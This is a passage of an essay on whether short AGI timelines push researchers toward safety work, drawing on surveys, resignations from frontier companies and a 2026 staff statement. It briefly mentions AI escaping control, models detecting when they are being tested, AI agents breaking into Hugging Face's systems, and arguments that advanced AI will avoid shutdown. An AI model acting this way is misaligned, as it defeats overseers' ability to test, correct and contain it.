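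But slow adoption by hospitals and law firms is weak evidence about AI companies, where safety researchers expect trouble. An AI company can adopt its own tools the day they work. Claude's share of Anthropic's research has risen rapidly, unlike the slow spread of electricity. An AI that escaped control inside such a company could do great harm before most offices had changed at all. O'Reilly quotes Narayanan as once saying that recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves its successors, would be no exception to the pattern of slow adoption. By July he was more guarded. He said the framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as one that self-improvement might cause, although he wasn't very worried about it.

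theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the whole dispute now comes down to whether AI will go on gaining abilities until it covers everything people can do. If it will, past technologies are a bad guide to jobs. theahura thinks the burden of proof has moved to those who say it won't, since companies can record people doing almost any task and train on the recordings. Erdil, who has long timelines, made forecasts that bear on this. Patel reports that he expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store, and that can fold laundry with a robot at roughly human speed, by next year.

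Even a fairly confident sceptic has to allow for being wrong. Erdil himself gives a substantial chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029, and a sceptic who accepted half of his figure would have a reason to prefer work that is useful whether or not one happens. Narayanan's work on evaluating agents seems to meet this standard, because companies need to know whether an agent is reliable before they deploy it, and safety researchers need to know when a test result is misleading. Ordinary science meets it less well, because a biologist who starts a ten-year project on a problem that AI solves in the fourth year will lose most of the value of the work, even if nothing terrible happens.

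## What surveys show about timelines and interest in safety

To test whether short timelines move researchers toward safety work, a survey would need to record when each person expects AGI, how interested they are in safety, and what they do afterwards. A set of interviews from 2022 comes closest. The interviewer asked about all three, but the sample was small and the shortest timeline category included anything up to 50 years. Larger surveys each leave out at least one of these questions.

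### Gates's interviews

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Nearly all had submitted papers to one of two leading machine-learning conferences, and 38 were PhD students. Gates asked whether and when they expected very general AI, perhaps able to replace people in all current jobs, including chief executive and scientist. Gates also presented arguments that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended and that they will have an incentive to avoid being shut off.

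In *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, Gates (2022) found that researchers who expected AGI sooner tended to be more interested in alignment research. Believing that AGI would happen at all was nearly a prerequisite for being concerned about it. But Gates asked only 55 people whether they would work on alignment. Three already did, 13 were interested, 35 said no, and the other four fell into none of these groups.

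"Early" here meant within 50 years, or by 2072, and about a third of the people who thought AGI would come expected it by then. The interviews therefore don't compare people who expect AGI in 2029 with people who expect it in 2040, the difference that matters for most of the arguments about careers. They also predate ChatGPT, which came out of natural language research later that year. None of the natural language researchers interviewed expected AGI within 50 years.

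Gates tended not to ask people about alignment work if they had dismissed AGI or rejected the arguments, to avoid frustrating them. Those people would mostly have said no, so leaving them out makes researchers look more interested in alignment work than they were. It probably also makes the link between timelines and interest look weaker than it was.

Five or six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers and 82 replied. Of these, 42 said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 said it had led them to do something new at work. Their timelines did not predict either response, and none of the 12 had said during the interview that they were interested in alignment research.

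This is only weak evidence. Even if all 13 interested people replied and were exactly as likely to act as everyone else, there would be a little over a one in ten chance that none of them would be among the 12 who took action. With so few people taking action, Gates could have missed a moderate effect of timelines. A new action might also have been something much smaller than a move into safety.

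Gates came to think that many researchers took the question to be whether they had enough freedom to take on an alignment project close to their existing research. Almost all the interested researchers wanted to learn more first, or needed a specific problem or an incentive. Those who said no mentioned other priorities and skills, or wanted to see examples of the danger in current systems. Interest in the work was only weakly related to agreement with the arguments for risk. This gives some support to the view that abilities and opportunities often decide whether researchers work on safety.

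In the interviews, researchers at higher-ranked universities were also more likely to believe that AGI would happen (a correlation of about 0.27) and to accept both arguments for danger (about 0.37). Gates didn't correct for the number of comparisons, so some of this may be due to chance. But researchers at leading departments may hear more about both AGI and safety, and may also have more freedom to change topic. Any of these factors could link timelines to safety work even if neither affects the other.

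Individual forecasts were also unstable. Of the 30 people who said at some point that AGI would never happen, nine gave a date elsewhere in the same conversation. Four of those nine put it more than 200 years away, but two put it within 50. If someone can say both "never" and "within 50 years" in an hour's conversation, a single questionnaire answer is a rough measure of what they believe, and rough measures tend to make real correlations harder to detect.

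### Safety researchers compared with other experts

Surveys can also compare people who do safety work with people who don't. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics, for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the average rating by group.

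| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

The averages in the safety column probably come from seven people. Field gives their share of the sample as 9.3%, which would be about ten out of 111, but every average in the column is a multiple of one seventh. If one of the seven had answered 5 instead of 1 to the first statement, their average would have risen by 0.57. Assuming their answers varied as much as everyone else's, the true gap between safety researchers and academics on that statement is probably between 0.3 and 2.4 points. A gap is therefore likely, but its size is very uncertain. The difference between academics and industry could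 easily be due to chance.

Field carried out the survey during a Cambridge fellowship that most of the safety researchers had taken part in. After a summer of reading and talking together, they may share views that other safety researchers don't.

The first statement is also a problem because it combines a date with a judgment about worry. Someone who expects AGI in 2060 might still think it worth worrying about now. Safety researchers also have a reason to reject the statement whatever led them to their job, since agreeing would imply that the job is pointless. They were more inclined than others to agree with the second statement, which doesn't mention worry. This is better evidence that they expect AGI sooner, because nobody has to wait for a new method if the existing ones are enough. The widest gap, though, is over whether people overstate the risks. This fits the idea that worry drives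 both beliefs and job choices at least as well as it fits the idea that timelines drive job choices.

The "timelines" item in Field's chart of correlations measures when respondents thought people *should* build AGI, from never to as fast as possible. Respondents who thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI tended to want AGI sooner. This correlation isn't evidence of when they expected AGI, because a person can expect it in 2029 and wish that nobody would ever build it.

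Two groups that gave dates in the first half of 2026 differed much more. In February, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, surveyed attendees. They defined AGI as AI able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. Among the 59 attendees who agreed to share their answers, the median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, and 22% gave a date of 2030 or earlier.

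*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May with its panel of AI experts. The survey defined AGI as AI that could outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in almost all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed and, if so, expected this to happen in 2050.

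The 17-year gap is approximate because the two groups defined AGI differently. The panel's definition excludes physical work, and several summit attendees said that including it had made their own dates later. But the panel's definition also requires AI to outperform very good professionals and a majority of experts to acknowledge that it has. These differences probably don't explain the whole gap, and safety leaders seem to expect AGI considerably sooner than AI experts in general.

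The gap could have several causes. One commenter on the summit results pointed out that people who think AGI is very far away have less reason to become safety leaders. In that case the gap is a selection effect, but it still reflects the influence of forecasts on who chose safety work. The organisers also decided whom to invite, and their choices could have created a gap even if no researcher ever changed jobs because of a forecast.

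Critics thought the guest list mattered a lot. One estimated that the invitees represented perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk, and objected that the organisers presented them as the field's leaders and key thinkers. Another named five groups with distinct outlooks, including academic machine-learning researchers, campaigners for a pause, and people around Anthropic. An attendee replied that about half of these groups were decently represented.

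### Differences within the safety field

Among the 59 summit attendees, those who expected AGI sooner tended to give a higher probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The correlation between expected date and estimated risk was −0.25, which means timelines account for roughly 6% of the variation in risk estimates. With so few people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.48 to just above zero.

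The narrow range of dates may have made the correlation smaller than it would be in a broader group. No attendee put the 50% date after 2045, so the survey can't compare people with short timelines to people who think AGI is a century away. The attendees had presumably all decided already that these risks deserved their attention, so a correlation among them is better evidence about how safety people set priorities than about how people choose safety over capabilities.

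Attendees who gave at least a 50% chance of AGI by 2032 leaned toward spending more on preventing takeover by misaligned AI, while those with later timelines leaned toward spending less. Overall, the group slightly favored spending less on this (−0.14 on a scale from −2 to 2) and favored spending more on preventing people from using AI to seize power (0.78).

One critic blamed that enthusiasm partly on the organisers, who had recommended memos by prominent people arguing for this priority. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered the survey before reading the memos, and that attendees' own votes soon determined which memos appeared first. The critic also thought the question was confusing. Some people may have imagined a growing budget and voted for more of everything, while others imagined a fixed budget and had to take money from other areas.

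The organisers asked which areas most needed significantly more resources and let each person choose up to three of 14. Although the group's median AGI date was 2033, only 15% chose technical safety research, which came tenth. Advocacy, policy and governance, and corporate advocacy were at the top. This may discourage machine-learning researchers, but technical research may have ranked low because it already gets a larger share of the field's people and money.

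An earlier survey suggests that many people join the field without short timelines. In 2024, the company AE Studio surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, nearly all recruited through posts on two online forums. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that most did not expect AGI within five years. Roughly 60% had been involved in alignment for less than two years, so a fair number must have joined recently without expecting AGI that soon.

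Some alignment researchers who told AE Studio they don't expect AGI within five years might still give it a 30% chance, and that chance might be their whole reason for working on alignment. The survey asked how strongly people agreed with a statement, so its answers can't distinguish a 30% chance from a 1% chance. Others might have had short timelines when they joined the field and changed their minds since, but this seems less likely because forecasts were mostly getting shorter during that period. In the surveys by Grace and colleagues, the 50% date moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023.

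The researchers also wrongly predicted that alignment researchers in general would expect AGI within five years. A newcomer who trusts the field's experts, and thinks they expect AGI sooner than they do, might shorten their own forecast to match. Safety work would then be a cause of short timelines, but those timelines would be based on a misunderstanding.

AE Studio also measured personality and found that alignment researchers scored higher than the general population on neuroticism, or sensitivity to negative emotion. This fits the idea that worry drives both researchers' timeline forecasts and their choice of work, but AE Studio didn't compare them with other AI researchers, who may well score just as high.

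Most respondents disagreed that alignment and capabilities research are mutually exclusive, but more than 60% supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. The anonymous data are public, so anyone can check whether the minority who expected AGI within five years answered these questions differently.

### Belief in AGI and the desire for speed

Expecting AGI can also make people more enthusiastic about building it. The best evidence comes from a University College London survey in June and July 2024. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, invited almost 100,000 researchers who had recently published AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses. Of the respondents, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. The team didn't define AGI and, as Tech Brew (2025) noted, didn't ask when it might arrive, so the 51% could include people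 who expect it as late as 2150.

Respondents were asked to name their biggest worry about AI. About 5% of those who thought AGI inevitable mentioned existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't. But those who thought AGI inevitable were also significantly more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Among all respondents, about 40% opposed developing it that quickly and 29% supported it, according to Tech Brew.

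The belief that AGI is coming went with both more concern about safety and more desire for speed. Perhaps the belief raises the stakes, and a person's other views determine which way they lean. Results on safety alone would suggest that belief in AGI pushes researchers toward safety work, while results on speed alone would suggest the opposite. Both effects also look small given that around 95% of those who believe in AGI named something else as their biggest worry.

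*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, a 2022 survey of researchers who work on language-processing AI, found a stronger link, but its questions were vaguer. Of those who thought AGI should be an important concern for their field, 74% also thought recent research had made significant progress toward it, compared with 37% of the rest. "Concern" could mean a danger or a subject that deserves attention, so an engineer eager to build AGI could have agreed with both statements.

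The wording of a survey question strongly affects how worried researchers seem. When Grace and colleagues asked for probabilities, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction, depending on the version of the question. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked for a single greatest worry, only 3% named existential risk. These results are compatible, because a researcher may think there's a 10% chance of extinction from AI and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. Neither answer is good evidence of whether that researcher would change jobs.

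Grace and colleagues probably have the best existing data on timelines and interest in safety. In 2023, 1,714 researchers told them when they expected machines to outperform people at every task. The team also asked about the priority of safety research, which respondents broadly agreed should be higher. Because different people received different questions, only some of the 1,714 will have answered both, but even a tenth of them would outnumber the people Gates asked about alignment work by about three to one. The breakdowns of the 2022 data that Gates consulted are by field, sector, career stage and how much people had already thought about the subject, not by the date they expected.

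An analysis of how timelines relate to safety work should account for where researchers studied. In all three of the group's surveys, researchers with a first degree from Asia expected human-level AI significantly sooner than those with one from North America. Many safety jobs are in the United States and Britain. If researchers educated in Asia take fewer of those jobs because of visas or distance, a simple comparison would understate the link between short timelines and safety work among people with the same options.

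### Surveys of company staff

The researchers whose choices matter most work at frontier companies, and few surveys reach them. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had in the past, and nine were academics. They invited 182 people, and found ten of the 25 through personal contacts and recommendations.

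Most of the company researchers saw a fairly clear path from current AI to systems that automate AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. These views concern how AGI might come about more than when, but someone who sees no obstacles will usually expect it sooner.

Participants offered several explanations for the divide. Some at the companies said that "deep believers" tend to leave academia and join them, which is a selection effect. Another participant said that insiders had watched AI overcome one supposed barrier after another, which would mean that the job changed their beliefs. Culture may strengthen both effects. Company leaders encourage staff to discuss AI that improves itself, whereas a PhD student said that an academic who raises it risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Sceptics added that companies have a reason to exaggerate because they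 want to impress investors.

If short timelines affect where people work, they may lead them to frontier companies, where they might do either capabilities or safety work. Gates's interviews provide some tentative support for this. Researchers in industry had slightly shorter timelines than academics, but academics were somewhat more interested in alignment research. Both differences were weak.

Some people who see serious risks in AI have still worked at AI companies. In the 2025 interviews, 20 of the 25 participants named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. At least six of those 20 must have been current or former company staff, since only 14 participants were neither. The study recruited partly through the network around MATS, the safety training programme, which may have raised the number of worried people in the sample.

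Conjecture, an AI safety startup, surveyed its employees in April 2023 about timelines and the risk of extinction, and received 23 responses. Because the survey covered only one company, it can't show how these employees differ from people who chose other employers. More people signed the July 2026 staff statement *Pacing the Frontier*, but the signatures don't include people who disagreed or didn't bother to sign.

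### Who answers

Only about 10% of the people invited to Field's survey responded, and O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%. If the people who respond differ from those who don't, a survey can show a correlation that doesn't exist among researchers as a whole.

Suppose that out of 10,000 researchers, half have short timelines, half are interested in safety, and the two are unrelated. Each of the four combinations then has 2,500 people. If 10% of each group responds, the survey correctly shows no connection. But suppose that people who have short timelines and care about safety find the survey especially interesting, and 20% of them respond. There are then 500 responses from that group and 250 from each of the others. Two thirds of the respondents with short timelines are interested in safety, compared with half of the rest, although there's no such difference in the field.

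The error can also go the other way. If people with long timelines and no interest in safety find the questions silly, and only 5% of them respond, the survey will get 125 responses from them and 250 from each of the other groups. Half of the respondents with short timelines will then be interested in safety, compared with two thirds of those with long timelines.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among the roughly 20,000 researchers whom Grace and colleagues invited to take their 2023 survey. He read the questions and declined because he thought many of them took an existential-risk perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This eases concern about bias from traits such as where people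 work, but offers less reassurance about bias from opinions, which the team couldn't observe in people who never answered.

### Following the same researchers over time

A better study would begin with researchers who don't yet work on safety and ask them the same questions every six months. Participants would give the probability of AGI by several fixed dates, under one definition, and say how worried they were about the risks. They would also report concrete steps, such as applying for a job or spending a day a week on a safety project, because Gates's follow-up suggests that stated interest alone is not a reliable measure. The study could also track job changes through public profiles, which would provide data on people who stopped replying.

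The Forecasting Research Institute already runs a panel of this kind, but it hasn't published a question about panelists' careers. It asked 264 experts and superforecasters to rate how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, and compared their answers after nine months. Most had barely changed their forecast, but 15% had raised it by more than a point and 11% had lowered it by more than a point. Changes in both directions are useful for studying career choices because, if shorter timelines lead people into safety work, longer timelines should make them less likely to enter it and perhaps more likely to leave.

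The panel would need to be much larger than 264. Suppose 15% of its members shorten their timelines a lot, and 10% of that group move into safety within two years, compared with 5% of researchers with steady forecasts. The study would then need about 2,000 people who stayed to the end to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. That is ambitious but possible, since it is less than half the number who answered the University College London survey.

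The three explanations of a correlation predict different results:

| Explanation | What the panel should show |
| --- | --- |
| Short timelines lead people to safety work | Forecasts shorten before the move, and people with equal worry beforehand still differ |
| Safety work shortens timelines | Forecasts shorten mainly after the move |
| Worry leads to both | Worry rises first, and forecasts add little to the prediction once worry is known |

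The table may be too simple. An alarming incident could both shorten a researcher's timelines and increase their worry, and a researcher already planning to move may start reading forecasts to prepare. Only an experiment would fully separate these possibilities.

Field ran a small experiment as part of the 2025 survey. Each person read one of four texts chosen at random. One was an excerpt from *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of AGI in the near future, and another was a magazine article that didn't mention AGI. Opinions shifted only slightly, and Field couldn't detect a difference between the texts. About 87 people reached this part of the survey, or roughly 22 per text, so only a large effect would have been detectable. Field measured opinions immediately after the reading and didn't ask about careers.

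In a larger experiment, experimenters could show half the participants evidence of rapid AI progress, without mentioning danger, and follow everyone for two years. But most people wouldn't change their forecasts much. If a fifth of them did, and this doubled their chance of moving into safety from 5% to 10%, the share of the whole group moving into safety would rise only from 5% to 6%. Detecting that difference would take about 8,000 people in each half. The experimenters would do better to measure more common steps, such as signing up for a course or applying for a fellowship.

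The effect of the job on beliefs is easier to test. MATS turns away most of its applicants, and those who barely got in should be much like those who barely missed out. Researchers could ask both groups for their timelines before the decision and again a year later. If timelines shortened more among those who got in, the programme would be the likely cause. Repeating the survey with applicants for capabilities jobs at a frontier company would help show whether safety work in particular shortens timelines, or whether seeing the newest models up close has that effect on anyone.

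## What researchers' career moves show

Career moves are better evidence than interest stated in a survey that a belief affects what people do, because people often give something up to change jobs. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he was two months away from owning his first shares in the company, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. It is harder to tell which belief led to a move. Someone who quits a frontier company may have come to expect AGI sooner, grown more worried about the risks, or stopped trusting the people in charge.

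The table lists moves in both directions. A dash means that the reported explanation doesn't include a forecast.

| Person | Date | Move | Forecast before | Forecast after | Stated reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Spring 2023 | Google to independent public speaking | 30 to 50 years or more | 5 to 20 years | To speak freely about the dangers |
| Yoshua Bengio | After ChatGPT's release in late 2022 | General AI research to safety research | Any catastrophe is remote | AI is much further along than he had assumed | His children's and grandchildren's future |
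| Daniel Kokotajlo | April 2024 | OpenAI to, later, the AI Futures Project | Already weighing short timelines in 2020 | Still short | Lost confidence in OpenAI |
| Jan Leike | May 2024 | OpenAI's alignment team to Anthropic | — | — | Products had taken priority over safety |
| John Schulman | 2024–2025 | OpenAI to Anthropic, then Thinking Machines | — | — | To focus on alignment (first move) |
| Tamay Besiroglu | 2025–2026 | Epoch AI to Mechanize, then Google DeepMind | — | Full automation is decades away (Mechanize's view) | To automate the economy fast |
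| Joe Carlsmith | Late 2025 | Open Philanthropy to Anthropic | — | — | Safety work on the strongest models |
| Joe Benton | August 2026 | Anthropic's safety team to METR | — | AI smarter than anyone alive, possibly within a couple of years | To make outside checks on companies work |
| Jacob Coxon | September 2026 | Anthropic's pretraining research to outside the industry | — | Extinction possible by the end of the decade (his colleagues' view) | Companies are racing to superintelligence |
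| David Robinson | October 2026 | Left OpenAI, where he led its launch safety reports | — | — | OpenAI's culture |

### Hinton and Bengio

Hinton and Bengio are the clearest cases of researchers who shortened their AGI timelines before changing their work. Both helped develop deep learning, the approach behind today's AI.

Hinton told the New York Times in May 2023 that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. Days later he estimated 5 to 20 years, without much confidence. By the end of the month he had signed a letter about the risk of extinction from AI, and TIME reported that he had stepped down from Google and warned of the dangers. He said he had left so that he could speak without considering the effect on Google, and that the company had acted very responsibly.

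But Hinton was 75, so he gave up much less by leaving than someone in mid-career would. His new forecast affected his public statements more than his work, and he didn't take a safety research job.

Bengio also changed his research. He writes in his October letter that when ChatGPT came out, he realised AI was much more advanced than he and many others had assumed, and that nobody knew how to control it. He decided to devote his life to reducing the risks because he couldn't bear to leave his children's and grandchildren's future to chance.

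Bengio says that until he saw ChatGPT, he didn't act on colleagues' warnings because he believed any catastrophe was remote. A researcher who had never heard those warnings might have seen ChatGPT in 2022 as a business opportunity. Bengio gave this account almost four years later, in a letter asking other people to change jobs, so it may be simpler than what really happened.

### The 2024 departures from OpenAI

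Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 and quit in April 2024, according to Fortune (2024). He had taken early AGI seriously since at least 2020, when he wrote about how to weigh short timelines against long ones, so that belief can't explain why he left when he did. He has said that he lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. His timelines still mattered, because someone who expects AGI in 2045 has little reason to care how the present managers would handle it when other people will probably be running the company by then.

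Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, resigned a month later and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*). William Saunders, who had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI much smarter than people, said he left because he didn't want to work for "the Titanic of AI" (Futurism, *Safety Theater*).

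The July 2026 list of signatories to *Pacing the Frontier* shows Leike at Anthropic, along with a William Saunders who is presumably the one who left OpenAI. Anthropic is also a frontier company, so people who left OpenAI only because they had come to expect AGI sooner would have had little reason to prefer it. Distrust of OpenAI explains these moves better, although short timelines may explain why they chose another frontier company over a university.

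Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's work on readiness for AGI, gave reasons for leaving that had little to do with AGI timelines. Obsolete's *End of an Era* reports that he found OpenAI's limits on what he could publish too strict, and that he had already told executives and the board much of what he thought the company needed to do.

### Coxon, Benton and Robinson

Coxon spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, before resigning. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces his resignation posts. Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He asked other researchers to think about what the next few years would feel like, and whether they wanted to start training a superintelligence without a rigorous understanding of its mind.

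That argument relies on short timelines, but Coxon didn't say in it that his own forecast had changed. He came closer to describing a change in the interview with Mills, where he said that AI was improving faster and becoming harder to monitor. Models' ability to detect when people were testing them had become "a daily fact" of the work. This and the pressure to win were his breaking point. He hadn't seen Anthropic, his employer, compromise on safety, but he expected that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners.

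It is hard to attribute Coxon's departure to his timelines, because his colleagues seem to have shared them and concluded that they should stay. In a Wall Street Journal passage that Revkin quotes, Coxon says many people in the industry now talk of "crunchtime" and the "endgame". He says staff at Anthropic understand the stakes but believe that nobody else will act responsibly. Unlike them, Coxon thought companies could still coordinate, and that entering the race without trying to do so was a reckless gamble.

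He may not have seen much of Anthropic's safety work. He was there for only four months, and *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) points out that he worked in pretraining, not alignment. On the other hand, he still owned shares in OpenAI, which a slowdown would probably make less valuable. *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown* (Grayson, 2026) reported that by November he was arguing at Stanford for slower AI development.

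Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August and said in September that he would soon join METR. He thinks people may share the world with AI agents smarter than anyone alive within the next couple of years, and that humanity may not survive. In his essay, he doesn't compare this very short timeline with what he believed earlier. His main reason for the move is that a company could go through an intelligence explosion or lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing, and he doubts that politicians will restrain companies while that is true. At METR he hopes to show that independent checks are possible.

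Benton did safety work before the move and will do it afterwards, so his case isn't evidence about whether short timelines take people out of capabilities work. It suggests that short timelines can change which safety job seems urgent, since an outside check is useful only if somebody sets it up before the intelligence explosion.

Robinson wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an October essay for The Atlantic, he said that AI companies weren't being nearly careful enough and that OpenAI's problem was its culture, not a missing rule. He wanted the rigour people expect at a nuclear plant. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his main argument, which is that OpenAI's practice of releasing a product, looking for problems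 and then improving its safeguards "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable.

Robinson cited the incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. Robinson's argument doesn't depend on when AGI arrives, and would apply equally for someone who thinks it is 20 years away, provided that AI keeps getting more capable until then. After three and a half years, he was also one of OpenAI's longest-serving employees, so he had seen much more of his employer than Coxon had.

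Of these researchers, only Hinton and Bengio describe shortening their timelines and then changing what they did. Most of the others seem to have already expected AGI soon, and their decisions to leave depended on what they thought of the company or the race to build AGI.

### Moves toward capabilities

People who join a frontier company to build better models seldom publish essays about it, so their reasons are harder to find. Mechanize's founders are an exception, and their timelines were fairly long. Carlsmith also wrote at length about joining a frontier company, but he took a safety job.

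Schulman's career shows that a single move can be misleading. He helped found OpenAI, then left for Anthropic in August 2024, saying he wanted to focus more on alignment. He left Anthropic about six months later, and *Pacing the Frontier* lists him as chief scientist of Thinking Machines, which trains AI models. Someone tracking these moves would have counted him as moving toward safety in 2024 and away from it the next year.

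The same list includes a Luke Drago at Thinking Machines, apparently the critic of Mechanize's argument that AGI is inevitable. In his comment, he warns that many proposals for a pause would leave too few people in control of AI. A researcher who believes that individual choices shape AI may see that belief as a reason to join an AI company or to avoid one.

Some people do capabilities work even though they are worried and expect rapid progress. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, said that AI models were doing more of the work every month and had significantly sped up the company's progress. He thought a rapid acceleration might be dangerous for society. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, wrote that he was "quite afraid" of every path he could see that didn't include a negotiated slowdown soon. Both still held these jobs when they signed.

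Other researchers have been surprised by AI's progress without changing jobs, so a study of resignations would not include them. Stephanie Chan, a research scientist at Google, wrote that after ten years in the field the speed of progress still surprised her every few months, however often she updated her predictions.

### Job flows

Suppose that 200 researchers change jobs after their timelines shorten, with 100 moving from capabilities to safety work and 100 moving the other way. If 50 of the first group and five of the second explain their moves publicly, readers will conclude that short timelines push people toward safety about ten times as often as toward capabilities, although the true numbers are equal.

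Data on whole populations avoid this problem, but they don't record motives. Nur Ahmed and colleagues reported in Science in 2023 that almost 70% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Most of that rise happened before short timelines were common, so pay and computing power probably explain most of it. SignalFire, an investment firm that tracks careers, reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. Some may have moved because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, but Anthropic was also growing fast. And an engineer who moves from OpenAI's training team to Anthropic's is still doing capabilities work.

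Forecasts of AGI mostly got shorter in the years before 2025. If this had moved a large share of researchers into safety, technical safety work should have grown faster than AI research as a whole. It grew more slowly, at 21% a year compared with 30 to 40% for the AI research workforce, which would shrink safety's share by 7 to 14% a year. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different sources and cover somewhat different periods. Safety's share may have held steady, but it is unlikely to have risen much.

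Counting jobs understates how many people want to move. In employment data, a researcher whose timelines shorten and who applies unsuccessfully for six safety jobs looks the same as one who never considered safety work. Applications to MATS rose 20-fold, or roughly 170% a year. Even if many applicants were students who would have applied to any AI programme, interest in safety work has probably grown much faster than the number of places.

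The best data would cover everyone who worked at a frontier company in a given year, including those who later left quietly, and show where they were working two years later. Someone could build much of this from public career profiles. Linking career moves to beliefs about timelines is harder, because almost nobody puts an AGI forecast on their profile.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

Researchers at frontier companies can also try to slow AI down without leaving. On July 28, 2026, employees of several companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

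On the first day, *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signatories. Anthropic employed 533 of them, or 47%. Another 330 were at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The software developer Simon Willison reported 1,324 signatories on August 2.

Coxon and Robinson were both among the first 1,134 signatories. Coxon resigned six weeks later and Robinson's resignation became public in early October, so both supported a collective approach before they left. But signing in July was a very poor predictor of leaving by October. Two resignations among 1,134 people is under 0.2%, and even if 20 others had left quietly over the same concerns, the share would be about 2%.

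Signing was easy because employers supported it. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes OpenAI's view that the world may at some point need to pace AI progress. Still, 267 people, almost a quarter of the signatories, signed anonymously. Some may have feared how a manager or future employer would react, while others may have wanted to avoid attention.

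The Decoder reports that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement. It also warns that signing doesn't always mean agreement. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't be excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought an attempt to pace AI could do more harm than good, but preferred a planned attempt to an improvised one. Schulman thought the statement was valuable because it showed everyone that others also saw a possible need to coordinate.

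The 70 public comments show people's reasons better than the statement does. More than half mention competition or the need to coordinate. Few give a date for superhuman AI, but Michael Tontchev, who leads work on a platform for safety tests at Meta, expects it within 3 to 10 years and doesn't think the methods for controlling it are on track to be ready. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI writes that many experts consider an intelligence explosion plausible within two years, and concludes that it is urgent to start building the means to coordinate.

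Several people link their shorter timelines to their own work. A year earlier, Alex Cloud of Anthropic wrote code himself and asked Claude for suggestions. Now he gives Claude high-level instructions and it runs the experiments. He expects AI development to become dramatically faster, perhaps with almost no human input, and doesn't see how competition between companies could produce a solution. Matthew Rahtz of Google had tested AI capabilities for three years but was still shocked by the recent pace.

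Safety researchers tended to ask for more time. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote that safety teams have to sprint every few months to prevent new risks, and will eventually face problems that take longer to solve. Zachary Kenton of Google thinks the problem of overseeing AI can be solved, but only with more research. People who already do safety work may benefit more from an extra year than from an extra colleague, which could explain why believing in short timelines leads them to support a petition rather than change jobs.

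In one comment, Grace Atwood of Anthropic says she doesn't think slowing down has to mean doing less research. She wants the industry to redirect more of its capabilities toward safety, which is close to the career choice researchers face, but made by whole companies. If companies did this together, a capabilities researcher could move into safety without resigning or competing for one of the scarce safety positions outside these companies.

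### A conditional pledge to stop together

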